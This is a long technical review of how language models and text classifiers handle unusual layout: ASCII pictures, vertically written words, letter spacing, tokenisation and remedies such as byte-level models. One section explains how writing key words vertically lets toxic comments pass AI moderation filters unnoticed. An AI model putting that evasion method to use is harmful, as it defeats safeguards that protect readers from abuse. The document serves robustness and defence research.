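| ASCIIBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0% | – |

With text alone, every model in the table did better than guessing, so the models can recover some information from the arrangement of characters. Every model that accepts images did better with an image. The text contains the same characters in the same arrangement, so the models failed to use some of the information in it. Giving a model both versions didn't help much. On ASCIIEval, GPT-5 scored 86.4% with both, slightly less than with the image alone.

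GPT-4o's text score is almost twice as high on ASCIIBench as on ASCIIEval, perhaps partly because of the similar wrong options in ASCIIEval. Both collections draw on public websites, so some pictures may have been in the models' training data. If so, the scores are higher than the models would get on new pictures.

Jia and colleagues found that models working from text did best on small pictures, while models working from images did better on larger ones, up to about 800 characters. They suggest that the most distinctive features of a small picture, such as an animal's face, often consist of a few neighbouring characters. A model can learn to associate that short string with the animal without relating one row to another. In a large picture the features extend over many rows, which makes the text harder to use but makes the image look more like an ordinary drawing.

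### Letters drawn with characters

Models can rely less on such associations when the letters are random. In *Perceptual Gaps*, Chong (2026) drew 500 random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits as large shapes made of keyboard characters, in more than 50 styles. The models, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to name the whole string. No model got any string exactly right, whether it received the drawing as text or as an image.

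An answer with one wrong letter counts as a failure, so Chong also measured how similar the answers were to the correct strings. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 39.4% similarity when given text and 55.5% when given images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was second best with text, at 19.2%. A word written vertically is an easier case, since its letters are ordinary characters and only their order in the token list is unusual.

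These scores come from models released by the end of 2025, and newer models are likely to do better. In Zhang and colleagues' Sokoban tests, GPT-6.1 located cells in small text grids almost without error. But those grids have one character per cell, and a model can identify a cell's content without recognising a shape.

According to *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), most models answered questions about the positions of objects more accurately from a grid of characters than from prose, and most accurately when given both. But when models had to draw the grid themselves, 12–50% of their drawings were correct, and drawing it before answering made their answers less accurate.

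### What is known about small encoders

The models in the line-breaking studies are all decoders whose tokenisers keep line breaks, and they learned to count because counting helped them predict common kinds of text. None of the studies of line breaks or character pictures described here tested a small fine-tuned encoder, so they give no direct evidence that an ordinary text classifier has these abilities.

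BERT cannot use the line-breaking method because its tokeniser deletes line breaks, so nothing in the token list marks where a count should start. RoBERTa and ModernBERT receive line breaks and could in principle learn to count from them. Their size would not necessarily prevent this, since the 160-million-parameter Pythia model is not much larger than BERT and predicted over a third of the line breaks.

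Pretraining may do less to teach an encoder than a decoder to count the characters in a line. A decoder has to predict a line break before the next word is available, while an encoder filling in a masked line break can also attend to the word after it. In a byte-level tokeniser, that word normally has a different token after a line break than after a space, so the encoder could often identify the missing line break without counting. This is an inference from how the tokenisers work, and checking it would require probing an encoder.

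Fine-tuning might teach a classifier to use layout if the labels depend on it, but Jia and colleagues' attempts suggest this is difficult. They trained Qwen3-8B, a decoder many times the size of BERT, on a separate set of 11,836 character pictures with their labels. Its accuracy on pictures given as text fell from 28.3% to 26.2%. Accuracy rose to 35.7% when the training answers included GPT-5's explanations of what the parts of each picture represent. The team thinks even this version mostly learned to recognise fragments of pictures.

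The training set was noisy, and a person who tried 100 of its questions got only 70% right. But a Qwen model that accepts images improved from 34.8% to 75.8% accuracy after training on pictures from the same set. The labels were therefore good enough to learn from when the input preserved each picture's shape.

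## What altered layout does to classification accuracy

A classifier receives a vertically written word as scattered letters, and models can only partly recover the word from them. The effect on the label is determined by how much the label depends on that word. In the main study measuring this effect, mentioned at the beginning, Li and colleagues gave twelve language models short texts with two or four important words written vertically.

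Li and colleagues first published these scores in an October 2024 preprint, before the paper appeared at a conference in 2025. The scores are for models released between 2022 and mid-2024, none of which is among the strongest today.

### Twelve models on five datasets

Li and colleagues took 100 texts from each dataset, with roughly equal numbers of each label, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. The prompts contained no examples. The table shows the average accuracy of the twelve models, along with the smallest and largest drops in accuracy for any single model.

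| Dataset and question | Normal layout | Some words vertical | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a film-review phrase favourable? | 93.8% | 62.7% | 27–42 |
| Rotten Tomatoes: is a film review favourable? | 90.4% | 56.7% | 25–45 |
| Jigsaw: is an online comment toxic? | 87.1% | 59.1% | 16–33 |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 85.3% | 65.3% | 16–26 |
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? | 83.8% | 49.4% | 25–41 |

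The models lost the least accuracy on QNLI. Li and colleagues suggest that two sentences can be related in several ways, so the words left in normal layout often still show the connection. Each QNLI item also contains both a question and a sentence, so four words may be a smaller share of the text than in a short review. In the shuffling experiments too, models trained on scrambled examples lost almost no accuracy on QNLI.

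On CoLA, writing just two words vertically lowered every model's accuracy to between 47% and 52%. Li and colleagues conclude that the models had essentially lost the ability to do the task. But the models may have been judging the altered sentences as ungrammatical, since a sentence with loose letters in the middle is not grammatical English when its tokens are read literally. A model that called every altered sentence ungrammatical would also score about 50%. Li and colleagues don't give a breakdown of the CoLA errors that would show which explanation is correct.

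Using a larger model helped little when words were vertical. Averaged over the five datasets, Llama 3 scored 54.6% with 8 billion parameters and 56.4% with 70 billion. The larger model's accuracy fell slightly more because it had been higher on normal text.

With only 100 texts per dataset, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Accuracy clearly fell, since it did so in all 60 comparisons, but the margin is too large to rank the models. Li and colleagues do compare two of them, noting that Llama 3.1 8B lost more accuracy than the older Llama 3 8B on four datasets. One of those four results comes from an error in the printed table, which gives the fall from 89% to 54% on Rotten Tomatoes as 45 points instead of 35. With the correct figure, the newer model lost more on three datasets and less on two.

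Rusert (2024), in *VertAttack*, found that fine-tuned encoders have a weakness similar to that of prompted language models. People, however, still labelled 77% of the altered texts correctly, compared with 81% of the originals.

### Errors in one direction

An accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds of text a model got wrong. For two datasets, Li and colleagues also published confusion matrices, tables that count how often a model gave each label to each kind of text.

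| Texts labelled correctly | Normal layout | Some words vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 43 of 50 (86%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |
| Harmless comments | 46 of 50 (92%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| Negative reviews | 49 of 54 (91%) | 13 of 54 (24%) |
| Positive reviews | 43 of 46 (93%) | 39 of 46 (85%) |

Nearly all the added errors were in one class. The model accepted harmless comments slightly more often than before, but it missed most of the toxic ones. It called 80 of the 100 reviews positive, up from 48.

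A comment is toxic because of something in it, so if the model doesn't recognise that part, what remains usually looks harmless. Reviews have no such obvious default, but an example from Li and colleagues suggests how the same thing can happen. A critic calls a film's topic worthwhile but complains that its choices are "contrived" and "artificial". With normal layout, GPT-4 labelled the review negative. When the two adjectives were written vertically, it read their first letters as a separate "c" and "a", treated the comparison as ambiguous, gave weight to "worthwhile" and answered "positive".

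The figures for positive reviews overstate the model's ability, because a model that called every review positive would get all of them right.

These matrices are weaker evidence than the main table. Each covers 100 texts, so the 28% for toxic comments is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 42%. Li and colleagues don't name the model, and its overall accuracies (89% falling to 62% for comments, 92% falling to 52% for reviews) match none of the twelve models in the main table. The drop in recognised toxic comments is far too large to be chance, but we don't know how many of the twelve models erred in the same direction.

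### How a filter fails silently

Moderation teams usually have to judge a filter by the comments it flags. In normal layout, the model flagged 47 of the 100 comments, and 43 of those were toxic. When some words were written vertically, it flagged 16, and 14 of those were toxic. A moderator who checked only the flagged comments would find the filter right about nine times in ten in both cases. With the vertical words, that moderator would not see the 36 toxic comments among the 84 the filter let through.

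Overall accuracy can be just as uninformative, because real comment sections contain a much smaller share of toxic comments than Li and colleagues' balanced sample. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments are toxic and the model's error rates are the same as in the test.

| | Normal layout | Some words vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments caught | 43 | 14 |
| Toxic comments missed | 7 | 36 |
| Harmless comments wrongly flagged | 76 | 38 |
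| Overall accuracy | 91.7% | 92.6% |

The filter's accuracy goes up even though it misses five times as many toxic comments. This example assumes all 1,000 comments contain vertical words. On a real site only a few would, so the overall figures would hardly change.

The classifier gives no warning either, because if it has two labels, it always outputs one of them, even when it can't interpret the word that should decide the label. The team would discover the problem only by reading a sample of the comments that passed or hearing about it from users.

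### Unread or misread

Vertical words could lower accuracy because the model gets no information from their letters, which would have the same effect as deleting the words. The letters could also reduce accuracy further, for instance if the model treats them as initials or as a sign that the whole text is garbled.

Testing a third version of each text, with the same words deleted, could separate the effect of losing the words from the effect of being misled by their letters. Suppose a model scores 93% on normal text and 63% with vertical words. If it also scores 63% with the words deleted, the letters probably contributed nothing. If it scores 75%, the letters misled the model and lowered accuracy by another 12 points. If it scores 50%, the model must have got some information from the vertical words.

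Li and colleagues did not include this version, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison for vertical words. Tao and colleagues came closest when they compared deleting words with putting wrong letters in them, but they chose the words at random and measured sentence similarity instead of labels.

Even equal average accuracy would not quite settle the question, because a model could fail on different texts in the two versions. In *perturber*, which presents a tool for making controlled changes to test questions, Tran (2026) swapped easily confused words in multiple-choice questions, and each model's accuracy barely changed. Yet about fifty of each model's answers changed, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. A proper test would therefore compare the labels text by text.

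The existing evidence favours "unread" but doesn't prove it. GPT-4's remarks about "c" and "a" suggest that it never connected those letters with the ones below them. Llama 3 8B's score of 42% on Rotten Tomatoes is only weak evidence of active misreading, because random guessing on 100 such texts would give a score at least that far from 50% about one time in eight. Deleting words could also produce a score below 50%, since a mixed review with its criticism removed contains only praise.

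Li and colleagues chose words to alter because they mattered to the label, so the accuracy losses they report are closer to a worst case than to the effect of vertical text in general. They also didn't test reviews with only unimportant words written vertically, which might keep their labels. Without that test, one can't tell how much of the loss comes from losing the key words and how much from the extra spaces and line breaks.

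As Li and colleagues made more words vertical, accuracy fell at first and then levelled off. They say this happened because the words that decide the label were already vertical. This hints that the clutter itself may do little harm, since accuracy might otherwise have kept falling, though a model that is already close to guessing has little accuracy left to lose.

### Attention weights as evidence

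Li and colleagues base their explanation of the errors partly on attention weights. In the two sentences described earlier, Llama 3.1 8B linked a key word, such as "miserable", strongly to the right label, but this link disappeared when the word was written vertically.

An attention weight alone doesn't show how much a token changes the result, because that also depends on the token's value vector. A weight of 0.4 on a value of 0.1 adds 0.04, while a weight of 0.05 on a value of 2 adds 0.1, so the token with the smaller weight can matter more.

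Information can also reach the label indirectly, because after the first layer a token's vector already contains information from other tokens. The letters of "miserable" could in principle pass their combined meaning to the last letter or to a line break, and the label could depend on that token instead. A chart of direct links from the letters to the label would not show this. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so a single text produces 1,024 sets of attention weights.

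For these two sentences, the weights show a link in the normal layout that is missing in the vertical version. One could test whether that link matters by looking at texts that the model labelled correctly despite their vertical words. On SST-2, Llama 3.1 8B got 51 of 100 right. If the links were just as weak in those texts, weak links alone would not explain the errors.

A stronger test would change the model's vectors directly, as researchers did with the character count in the line-breaking experiments. This test would replace the vectors of the scattered letters with information from the whole word "miserable" and check whether the label returned to "negative". Li and colleagues didn't do this, so their charts fit the explanation that the model failed to assemble the word but don't establish it.

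### Models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the test on newer models. Several studies cover related problems, and their results differ according to the task.

In the most detailed study, *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted spaces inside words, as happens when a program extracts text from a scanned document. They varied the share of possible places that received a space from 0 to 100%. The models got two versions of a document and had to list the lines missing from one. The documents were contracts, changes to computer code, and collections of school mathematics problems.

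GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku all did worst at intermediate rates of space insertion and partly recovered when a space separated every pair of letters. Loss of information alone wouldn't explain this recovery. Tong and colleagues propose that models process nearly normal text word by word and fully spaced text letter by letter, and that neither method works well on a mixture. In support of this, the drop in accuracy at intermediate rates mostly disappeared for the contracts and mathematics texts when the spaces followed a regular pattern. The explanation doesn't fit Grok 4.1 Fast, which mostly got worse as the number of spaces increased.

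When Tong and colleagues asked the models to solve single mathematics problems instead, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku stayed close to their best accuracy at every rate, and only Gemini's accuracy clearly dipped. Finding a missing line requires exact matching, whereas solving a problem depends on what the text means. Most classification is more like solving a problem, which suggests that strong recent models would often label letter-spaced text correctly. Vertical words may still be harder, because their letters can be further apart in the token list.

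*Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing errors and changes in spacing lowered leading models' accuracy by several points, and that commercial models were about as sensitive as openly available ones. These losses are much smaller than those in the vertical-word test, but the changes to the text were also milder.

Vertical writing can cause errors even without a text tokeniser. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Vertically Written Japanese Text* (2025) tested models on images of Japanese, which people write both across and down the page. The models, including GPT-5, made more errors on the vertical text. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL, sometimes read it in horizontal order. Training on vertical examples greatly improved performance, so part of the problem was probably too little vertical text in the models' earlier training.

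However, GPT-6.1 located cells in small text grids almost without error. A model that can do this may well be able to assemble a vertical word if it detects one. The losses of 16 to 45 points are therefore a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026, and it is not known whether these models still lose accuracy, or how much.

The date matters less for fine-tuned encoders, because a BERT classifier that a company installed in 2020 and still uses has the same tokeniser and weights it had then, whatever newer models can do.

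### How people read vertical text

Li and colleagues also had three graduate students, all native English speakers, label texts in both layouts from every dataset except CoLA. Their accuracy averaged 95.25% in each layout and changed by no more than a third of a percentage point on any dataset.

There were only three readers, and they saw each text in both layouts. Li and colleagues shuffled the order to prevent memorisation, but readers could still recognise a review they had already seen. The results cover accuracy but not reading time, so they show that people can read vertical words but not how easily.

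Vertical layout does slow human readers. Yu, Park and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing reading speed for horizontal and vertical English text*, measured how fast 24 young adults could read sentences aloud while getting 80% of the words right. On average, they read horizontal text 2.39 times as fast as upright letters stacked in a column, and 1.81 times as fast as lines turned on their side. The table gives speeds in words per minute.

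| Presentation | Horizontal | Stacked letters |
|---|---|---|
| One word at a time, lower case | 706 | 328 |
| One word at a time, capitals | 611 | 372 |
| Block of four lines, lower case | 623 | 187 |
| Block of four lines, capitals | 508 | 225 |

Stacked text slowed readers most when they had to move their eyes through a block of it, perhaps because they had little practice moving their eyes downwards. But it also slowed them when single words appeared one at a time in the same place, so eye movements can't be the whole reason.

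Yu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the visual span, the number of letters a person can recognise without moving their eyes. To measure it, they showed random groups of three letters for about a tenth of a second at various distances from where the reader was looking. At that point, readers recognised 98% of letters in horizontal groups and 96% in stacked ones. Further away, accuracy fell faster for stacked letters, so readers could take in fewer of them at once. Visual span and reading speed were closely correlated across the layouts (0.94 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation), although Yu and colleagues note that this doesn't prove that one causes the other.

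Practice also seems to matter. *Vertical and horizontal reading training in patients with hemianopia* reports that Chinese and Japanese readers who are used to both directions perform equally well in each. The comparison with English is imperfect because a Chinese character keeps its shape in either direction, whereas a stacked English word loses its familiar outline.

People and language models both do worse with layouts they have rarely seen. People mostly just read more slowly. Judging by the speeds for lower-case blocks, a reader would take about 0.9 seconds longer to read four stacked words than four normal ones, plus the time needed to notice the change of direction. A puzzled reader can also look again, but an encoder can't because it has a fixed number of layers.

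### When a blind spot becomes exploitable

A classification error is useful to someone who wants to get past a filter only if people can still read the text. A toxicity classifier can miss a word written vertically that readers still understand. A string of random letters would also pass the filter, but it would insult nobody because nobody could read it.

The effect on accuracy also depends on who controls the layout. A scanner may accidentally break up words in an invoice, which may cause a classifier to misfile it. But someone who wants to get a comment past a filter can choose which words to break up, so errors can concentrate in the comments the filter is meant to catch. Accuracy on ordinary or randomly damaged comments is therefore a poor guide to how the filter performs against people trying to avoid it.

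Li and colleagues found that vertical words made the filter let harmful comments through rather than flag harmless ones. Hostile writers can exploit this error, and nobody is alerted when it happens. The problem extends beyond vertical words. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues report that moderation systems built on large language models can miss harmful content that people readily recognise, because the systems work mainly on tokens and overlook visual cues.

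People read vertical text more slowly, which puts some limit on its use for evading filters. A reader may not mind a few vertical words, but a long message in stacked letters would be tiring and conspicuous. Most vertical text has an innocent purpose, as in word puzzles and acrostic poems, so a filter that blocked all of it would mostly block harmless text.

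## Remedies and what they cost

A filter can't simply reject text with an unusual layout, so its operators need a way for the classifier to interpret it. They can change the text before the tokeniser runs, change the training or the prompt, or choose a model that takes a different kind of input. Repairing damaged letters takes fairly little work, but restoring rows and columns is harder.

### Repairing characters and spelling

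Cleaning the input doesn't require changing the model. NFKC normalisation turns many styled letters back into plain ones, so the tokenizer produces the usual tokens. It doesn't correct misspellings or rejoin words that have spaces between their letters.

A spelling corrector can change "doctro" to "doctor" before the tokeniser runs, so Llama 3.2 receives one token instead of three. Tao and colleagues note that spelling correction and normalisation are still the usual approach in working systems. They also cite Pruthi and colleagues, who in 2019 used a separate word-recognition model to defend against misspellings.

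Noise experiments by Tao and colleagues suggest that a corrector would help small embedding models most, though they did not test one. These models lost far more performance from wrong letters than from missing words, so restoring the letters could recover a lot. The researchers expect less benefit for large language models, whose performance declines more gradually as noise increases.

A corrector also introduces errors. Suppose 2% of words are misspelled, and the corrector repairs 90% of them but wrongly changes 1% of the correct words. In 1,000 words, it would repair 18 and damage about 10. The damaged words would often be surnames, technical terms or names in program code, because these look most like errors.

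### Rebuilding the reading order

Vertical words need a different repair. It has to happen before BERT's tokeniser runs, because that tokeniser discards the line breaks. A program can place the text in a grid, one row per line, and look for dictionary words running downwards:

```
s s
u e
n a
```

The first column gives "sun" and the third gives "sea". The program can then write both words on one line, and the tokeniser produces their usual tokens.

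Words also appear in columns by accident. Suppose a text has ten lines of 40 letters, and the program's dictionary lists 1,000 three-letter words. A three-letter string can run downwards from 320 places (40 columns with eight starting rows each), and there are 26³ = 17,576 possible strings. If all letters were equally common, the program would find about 18 accidental words. If the dictionary instead listed 15,000 six-letter words, only about one such text in a hundred would contain one by accident. Requiring a minimum word length prevents most false finds, but the program then misses short words such as "sun" and "sea".

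Rearranging text to recover a vertical word can do damage even when the word is really there. An acrostic poem contains such a word, but its lines also have to make sense across the page. Rearranging a table can separate values from their labels, and changing the spacing of a Python program can change what it does.

Some scripts are traditionally written vertically. Chinese, for example, was traditionally written in columns that run from top to bottom, starting at the right. *CHURRO* (2025), which presents a model fine-tuned to transcribe historical documents, shows such a page in Classical Chinese. A general model that accepts images left out or rearranged much of the text, apparently because it treated the text as rows running from left to right. The fine-tuned model kept the correct order. This is a single example, but it shows why a program has to identify the script before it applies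 a reading-order rule.

A safer design classifies both the original text and the changed version, and flags the text if the classifier flags either one. This doubles the computation for every text the program changes and can add false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 8% of harmless texts in each version, the combined rate lies between 8% and 16%.

### Training on noisy text

Developers can also train the model on damaged text. Tao and colleagues trained two BERT models on pairs of sentences that should get similar vectors. For one model, they replaced half the pairs with pairs made of a clean sentence and a copy containing wrong letters. When 10% of the characters in the test text were replaced, the model trained on damaged text kept 59% of its original score, while the ordinary model kept 52%. The model trained on damaged text did slightly worse on clean text.

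The training recovered only about a seventh of the loss, and the model still did worse than the character-based CANINE in a similar test. Training on wrong letters alone helped only with wrong letters. Training on a mixture of wrong letters, keyboard slips and missing words helped just as much with wrong letters and also kept the model robust to missing words.

Noise training also improved labels from language models. After it, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 13% more accurate at identifying news topics at a noise rate of 30%, and its accuracy on clean text rose from 67% to 68%. Qwen2.5-7B gained 5%, 6% and 19% on film reviews at noise rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, even though the team trained only about 0.5% of its parameters. It did no worse on clean text. Tao and colleagues caution that the gain can be smaller when a task needs only the most likely label, since noise may shift the model's probabilities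 without changing which label is most likely.

Noise training does not make the model more expensive to run, but the developer has to predict what kinds of damage will occur and test each model separately. In the experiments with language models, noise training made the models differ more in how they responded to wrong letters.

Li and colleagues did not try fine-tuning on vertical words, because they lacked the data and computing power. A developer could produce the data by rewriting labelled examples vertically. But BERT's tokeniser removes line breaks, and training could not restore them.

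### Splitting words at random

A model that always receives "doctor" as one token gets little training in recognizing the word from smaller pieces. Random re-splitting provides that training by splitting the same text into different tokens.

Kudo's subword regularisation, introduced with Unigram in 2018, chooses among the possible splits according to their probabilities. In the earlier example, it would split "runny" as `run, ny` about 85% of the time, `run, n, y` about 13% and `r, un, ny` about 2%. BPE-dropout, from 2020, randomly skips merges instead. In the earlier toy vocabulary, skipping the fourth merge leaves "sunny" as `sun, ny`.

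Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *STOCHASTOK*, point out that BPE-dropout is hard to apply to an existing model, because it can produce pieces that the model's vocabulary lacks. Their own method starts from the usual tokens:

1. Choose a token at random.
2. Replace it with two vocabulary entries that together spell the same string. If there are none, as with a single letter, leave it alone.
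3. Repeat this for a set fraction of the number of tokens, by default a tenth, so a text of 100 tokens goes through ten rounds.

"Sunny" might become "sun" and "ny", and a later round might split "sun" into "s" and "un". The model already has an embedding for every piece, so the method works with any tokeniser and any pretrained model.

The team pretrained a model with 50 million parameters in this way, then fine-tuned it on word games, such as finding which of four words contains the most n's. It quickly reached near-perfect accuracy. Models pretrained with fixed splits or with BPE-dropout did much worse. Random splitting did not lower scores on standard language tests. The team could also add the skill later, with 2,000 extra training steps for a model that had already completed 30,000 steps with fixed splits.

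In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training also protects a model against unusual splits. They fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on the word games. With ordinary fine-tuning, unusual splits lowered its accuracy by 29.8%. When the fine-tuning included enough random splits, accuracy stayed almost constant even with three extra splits for every original token, and accuracy with normal tokens did not fall. Random splitting during pretraining alone gave a small model only mild protection.

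They also found a weakness in Sims and colleagues' method, which produces some splits more often than others and some not at all. When they searched for the split most likely to cause a mistake, models trained on a more even selection of splits did better. But someone typing into a comment box can't normally choose the split, because the site's tokeniser makes it.

The extra work is in training, where Steger and colleagues used ten random versions of each of 10,000 examples. The tokeniser works as before when the model is in use. Random re-splitting can teach a model that d, o, c, t, o, r spells "doctor". But it never puts a space or a line break between letters, so the model isn't trained on the different tokens that Llama's tokeniser produces for "d o c t o r", or on letters separated by line breaks.

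### Prompts and worked examples

Users of a large language model can change the prompt without retraining the model. Li and colleagues first added the instruction to "think step by step" to their test with vertical words. Average accuracy across all twelve models and five datasets rose only from 58.6% to 59.3%. GPT-4o improved on every dataset, by one to six points, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly got worse. The models wrote out their reasoning but did not detect that some words ran down the page.

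Next, the team told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that some words were vertical and asked them to reconstruct the sentence before labelling it. This helped a little. GPT-3.5, for example, gained two points on film-review phrases.

Three worked examples helped much more. Each included a manually written analysis that identified the vertical words and rebuilt the sentence. GPT-3.5 gained 15 points on the same phrases, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to their accuracy on normal text. Among smaller models, Gemma 2 9B gained about 19 points and Llama 3.1 8B about 15. The team tested each model on only 100 texts from each of two datasets.

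Li and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning failed because the models did not recognize the format. That can't be the whole explanation, since describing the format to them helped so little. The examples also demonstrated a procedure. In one answer, GPT-4 spelled out "overburdened", "complicated" and "banal" letter by letter, put the words back into the sentence and correctly called the review negative.

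This remedy needs new examples for each task. The examples make every prompt longer, even when the text has no vertical words, and the model has to write an analysis instead of a single label. A fine-tuned encoder such as BERT can't use the examples because it doesn't take instructions.

Examples in the prompt can also help with unusual splits. Steger and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten solved word games before each question. On questions with unusual splits, accuracy was 72.3% when the examples had normal tokens and 80.7% when they also had many unusual splits. The gains were smaller on general multiple-choice tests, and there was no gain on COPA, a test about cause and effect.

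### Models that reason before answering

Developers now go well beyond prompt instructions and train models to reason at length. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, measured how much this helps with spelling by testing Qwen3.8-27B on CUTE, a set of English tasks such as inserting and replacing letters, and on a similar set for Chinese characters. With reasoning on, its score rose from 75.2% to 89.4% on CUTE and from 54.4% to 87.8% on the Chinese tasks.

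Reasoning also made a large difference in the Sokoban tests described earlier. A model that can write out letters and coordinates can evidently make up for much of what its tokens obscure. Recent reasoning models would probably handle vertical words better than the models of 2024 did, but these results don't show whether a model would recognise such words without a hint. If it mistakes the letters for initials, further reasoning may not help.

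Training can also target layout directly. *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* proposes training models to draw layouts as grids of characters.

Reasoning is slow and expensive. On one CUTE task, deleting a word from a sentence, Qwen3.8 wrote an average of 3,306 tokens per question and hit the output limit in 36 of 100 cases. Prompted models already cost more than 20 times as much per text as encoders in Valdes Gonzalez's comparison. An operator could limit the cost by sending only texts with suspicious layout to a reasoning model. For a million texts, an encoder costs about $10. Sending 1% of them to a model that charges $2,000 per million would add $20, or more if the model reasons at length. The system would still miss any text that the first check failed to select.

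### Characters, bytes and learned patches

If every token is a single character or byte, a misspelling can't break a familiar token into pieces. CANINE's advantage on text with wrong letters supports this, as does Altıntaş and colleagues' observation that tokenisers with many whole-word tokens tend to be more vulnerable to noise than those with smaller units.

The drawback is a token list about four times as long, by Gigant and colleagues' estimate. Several designs shorten this list inside the network. CANINE combines the vectors of neighbouring characters. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) groups bytes into patches and starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. H-Net learns where to put the boundaries during training.

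*Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design to convert an existing subword model, Olmo 3 7B, into one that reads bytes. A small network processes the bytes, and a boundary predictor divides them into patches. The large transformer then receives one vector per patch, and a second small network turns its output back into bytes. Most of the computation therefore depends on the number of patches, not bytes.

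| Model | Input | Character tasks | Code | Mathematics | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Subwords | 56.0 | 39.5 | 55.3 | 66.3 |
| Bolmo 7B | Bytes in patches | 75.1 | 40.7 | 48.9 | 65.5 |
| BLT 7B | Bytes in patches | 49.3 | 31.6 | 15.7 | 49.0 |
| EvaByte 6.5B | Bytes | 47.3 | 31.2 | 27.0 | 54.0 |

The older byte models did worse than Olmo 3 even on character tasks, which Minixhofer and colleagues suggest is because Olmo 3 probably had much more training. A model evidently needs more than access to the letters to use them well. Bolmo's training included practice material for character tasks, but Bolmo still beat a version of Olmo 3 that received the same extra training. The main stage of the conversion used 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget.

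*Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) reports a similar conversion of Llama 3.2 3B into an H-Net. After the first of two training stages, the new model was more accurate than the original on several kinds of altered text, including AntSpeak, which writes everything in capitals with a space between letters. The second stage reduced this robustness. The first-stage result is more encouraging than the byte-based ByT5 model's large losses on letter-spaced questions, and it suggests that a byte model's training matters as well as its input.

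Patches may also bring back some of the original problem. Bolmo learns its boundaries from a subword tokeniser, which puts every letter of "s u n" in a separate token. If the boundary predictor does the same, the large transformer again receives three separate units.

### The cost of using every byte

Instead of using patches, Zhang and colleagues removed every merged token from Qwen3.8-27B, which reduced its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384. They then trained the model further on 4.77 gigabytes of text, which took about 1,430 hours of graphics-card time. The results below are for both versions without reasoning.

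| Measure | Original | Byte version |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 79.4% | 78.1% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.9% | 76.2% |
| Chinese exam questions (C-Eval) | 88.1% | 83.4% |
| English letter and word tasks (CUTE) | 75.2% | 84.0% |
| Chinese character tasks | 54.4% | 64.0% |
| Time to process 65,536 bytes of Chinese text | 4.5 seconds | 29.6 seconds |
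| English characters written per second | 115 | 24 |

A classifier produces almost no output, so the time it takes to process the input matters most. The byte version took 6.5 times as long, although its token list was only about 3.2 times as long. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest of the slowdown to less optimised software, which other developers could improve.

The byte version also lost some knowledge. Its score on picking a Chinese character that sounds the same as a given one fell from 96.5% to 57.5%, and reasoning recovered only part of the loss. The extra training text was all in Chinese and English. In a small test with one question in each of 22 languages, the original model answered all 22 correctly, while the byte version answered 13 correctly.

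With reasoning on, the byte version scored 91.2% on CUTE and the original subword model scored 89.4%. Most of the advantage of bytes disappears when a subword model can spell words out before answering. An encoder that produces its label in a single pass can't do this, so it may gain more from smaller tokens.

### Why bytes don't supply columns

Bytes preserve letters and line breaks, but they still form one long list, so the distance from a letter to the one below it varies with line length. Bytes also increase that distance, because a line of 40 visible characters takes up 41 bytes, including the line break, but only about nine subwords.

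In plain English text, bytes do make columns easier to count. Each letter, space and line feed is one byte, so a model can count tokens instead of adding up their lengths. Accents and other scripts upset this count:

```
crème brûlée 9
apple tart   8
```

Both prices have 13 characters before them. But UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text as bytes, needs two bytes for each accented letter here, so the upper price has 16 bytes before it and the lower one has 13. A Chinese character takes three bytes and is usually about as wide as two Latin letters.

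Zhang and colleagues also found that direct access to bytes doesn't make a model good at finding positions. Without reasoning, the byte version scored 24.5% at finding the character at a given position in a Chinese text, compared with 23.0% for the original version.

A position encoding with separate row and column numbers, such as 2D-RoPE, addresses the problem more directly. If the model also reads text as bytes, the column number should match the column on the page in plain English text, though this is an inference from how the two methods work.

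### Models given page coordinates

When text-recognition software reads a scanned form or invoice, it also records a box around each word or line. Layout-aware models such as LayoutLM receive the coordinates of these boxes along with the tokens. If each letter of a vertical "sun" has its own box, all three letters have nearly the same horizontal position and increasing vertical positions, however long the surrounding lines are. The coordinates don't change the tokens, so the model still has to combine the letters into a word.

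Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Deficiencies of Pre-trained Text-and-Layout Models*, argue that tests have exaggerated how well these models work. One popular test uses FUNSD, a collection of 199 scanned forms in which a model must find items such as questions and answers. Annotators drew a box around each block of text and used the same blocks as the correct items. All the words in an item therefore had identical coordinates, so a model could find where the item ended without using the meaning of the words.

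The team corrected the labels and separated the boxes from the items. They then tested three models with the normal boxes, with only the boxes of single words, and with randomly shifted, clipped or rotated boxes. The table gives each model's F1 scores.

| Model | Original FUNSD | Corrected labels | Corrected, word boxes only | Corrected, disturbed boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3, base | 90.9 | 82.3 | 50.5 | 64.0 |
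| LayoutLMv3, large | 91.7 | 83.9 | 42.5 | 69.4 |
| GeoLayoutLM | 91.1 | 83.6 | 38.0 | 82.9 |

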